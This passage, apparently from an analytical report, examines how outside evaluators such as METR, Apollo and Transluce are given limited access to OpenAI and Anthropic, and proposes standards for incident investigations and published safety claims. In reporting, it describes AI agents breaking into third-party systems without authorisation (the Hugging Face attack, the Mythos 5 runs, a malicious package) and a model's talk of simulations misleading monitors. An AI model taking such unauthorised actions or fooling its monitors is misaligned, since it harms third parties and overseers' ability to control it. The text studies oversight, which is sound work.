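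| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their full reasoning, selected evaluations and many old transcripts | OpenAI can ask for the removal of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

The narrow categories in the first row are an improvement, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's two November reports. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

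The last restriction on Transluce is the most serious in the table. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was internal-only. If Transluce found signs of similar behaviour in another internal-only model, it could tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the complete findings, but it couldn't tell the public. Transluce can at least publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

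Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that under its agreement it can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in some other way. Apollo can therefore use an employee's remark to decide which logs to read, but can't cite the remark as evidence. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

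METR's first assessment under the November agreement will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. This would give it some of the access to training it lacked in August, though only for that run. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He is glad the whole programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but he argues it does not meet Altman's promise.

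### How independent the reviews are

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges rejects the comparison with bank inspectors, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such personal ties to a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

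The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer than the one about friendships. A bank can't dismiss its inspectors because it dislikes their findings. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board lets an aircraft's manufacturer help investigate a crash, but the board can subpoena records and publishes its own conclusions. METR has no subpoena power and no right to return. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older statement, says that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. METR's role has since grown without any increase in its legal powers.

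METR's report on the Hugging Face attack provides better evidence for this objection than its critics have. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They write that this affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their substantive claims, and nothing suggests that those are false. But readers can't tell which judgement calls favoured OpenAI, and a report's emphasis can mislead them even when its facts are accurate.

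The investigators also disclose that they had no direct access to OpenAI's data and had to request each set of transcripts. They relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, though they noticed no sign of redaction. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report, which they had not seen before publication. Because AI agents did so much of the reading, the investigators are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

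The review was still worth having, since OpenAI could have published only its own account. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and it spoke in some depth with nine researchers. It also tested whether its transcripts were complete, which few readers of a company's report could do. The findings deserve more trust than a company's description of itself, but less than a report from an investigator who can demand records.

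### The companies' reasons for restriction

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It presents embedded evaluators as the solution, who see this information and share their evidence and conclusions with the public. OpenAI gave intellectual property as its reason for most of the redactions that METR describes.

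These reasons justify different restrictions. Customers' privacy is a good reason to remove names and messages from a published transcript, but not to withhold the number of customers affected. Trade secrets are a good reason to keep training details from competitors, but a weaker reason to keep them from an investigator who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Declaring the agents' training out of scope withheld those details from such an investigator.

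Security often justifies delaying publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. If an assessor discovers an open route out of a test environment, the company should close it first. But if the finding is that agents broke into another company in July, there may be nothing to fix, and a delay mainly gives the developer time to prepare its response. A fixed maximum delay, with exceptions for specific unrepaired flaws, would cover both cases.

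Locking away the model behind the Hugging Face attack was a reasonable emergency measure, but while it stays locked away, nobody can run experiments to find out why it behaved as it did. OpenAI could restore the model on isolated machines for supervised reruns, which would carry much less risk than returning it to ordinary research use.

### METR's proposals for root-cause investigations

METR had published a proposal for investigating AI incidents on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. Under the proposal, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, developers would keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against the intentions of their developers or users, and would investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead those investigations, or at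 least review them closely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had documented 44 incidents of the kind developers would record.

The first part of an investigation would establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The second part would look for the cause by asking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause or only the latest symptom.

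METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, and to read complete transcripts or use the original environments. It also wants them to be able to interview staff and search the training data with AI classifiers to find out how often similar incidents happened during training. It would also help to run *ablations*, experiments in which researchers remove part of the training data, train again and see whether the behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with narrower early reports to give the public the basic facts.

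At OpenAI, METR got the interviews and most of the transcripts, but not the main model or the training data. Anthropic itself searched its training logs and trained a second version of Mythos 5. An outside team with the same access might have designed those experiments differently, for example by testing the penalty for unnecessary questions separately.

If only the worst incidents get a deep investigation, somebody has to decide which ones are worst, usually before anyone understands them. OpenAI had this problem with the message board that one of its teams noticed in May. A simple trigger for a deep investigation, such as any unauthorised access to another organisation's system, would leave the developer less room to decide that an incident isn't serious enough.

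### What outsiders can check in the Mythos 5 transcript

Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, with redactions, so that others can build on its analysis. Unlike a summary, the transcript lets outsiders check whether Anthropic's quotations are fair in context, label the model's actions themselves and compare their counts with Anthropic's.

Outside researchers can also improve on some of the tests. They could show the tool outputs to several other models, with and without the false instruction about internet access, and see how much difference the instruction makes. Developers of monitors could test whether the model's talk of simulations misleads their own systems, as it did Anthropic's.

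The most important experiments are much harder to repeat. Mythos 5 ran without its usual safeguards against hacking, so a customer who resumed the transcript on the public service might get a refusal that provides no evidence about the original behaviour. Customers also don't control the model's written reasoning the way Anthropic's researchers did. Repeating the tests of the model's internal activity requires its weights.

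The central question is whether the model had good evidence that its targets were real, and much of that evidence consists of real names, addresses and certificates. Redacting these details protects the victims, but it may also make the environment look less real to an outside reader than it did to the model, which would make the model's mistake seem more excusable. Anthropic could reduce this problem by replacing each detail with a description, such as "the name of a real security company, founded more than ten years ago".

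The transcript covers one of the seven runs in the four incidents. Anthropic chose the run it found most concerning, so it can't have picked the transcript to flatter its model. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's milder judgements of Opus 4.7 and the internal research model without their transcripts. The transcript also doesn't show what happened on the 15 systems that installed the malicious package. Outsiders would need records from PyPI or the security companies to learn that, and those records could also confirm that some of the transcript's entries are genuine.

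### What a published claim should state

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators take a developer's specific safety claim, try to verify or refute it, and report the result publicly. Apollo will examine four such claims at OpenAI, including the claim that models have not tried to undermine OpenAI's control over them during internal use. To test that claim, Apollo will first have to establish how much internal use the logs cover and how many attempts its search would miss.

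A claim is much easier to check if the company supplies this information with it. Take Anthropic's statement in September that its wide search "found no other cases of similar or worse severity" than the four incidents. A published claim from logs should state:

1. What counts as a case. Anthropic describes the incidents as unauthorised access to real third-party systems, but the statement sets no threshold for "similar" severity. A reader can't tell whether a serious attempt that failed would count.
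2. Which logs the search covered, and out of how many. The company gives the number of transcripts it searched and lists the main types, but it included only "many" of the evaluations unrelated to hacking. It doesn't give the total number in existence or any dates.
3. How the search worked and how much it would miss. Anthropic describes both stages of the search, but its only evidence of recall is that the search found the four known incidents again.
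4. Who chose the logs and who checked the result. Anthropic did the search itself. METR's agreement covers the four incidents and transcripts beyond them, but the announcement does not commit METR to repeating the wide search.
5. What the company withheld, and why. The statement doesn't mention any lesser cases that the search may have found, or say whether there were none.
6. Which models and conditions the claim applies to. This one concerns past transcripts. It is not a prediction about Anthropic's next model, and the company doesn't present it as one.

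Anthropic could supply most of the missing details in a short paragraph, and none of them would reveal how it trains its models.
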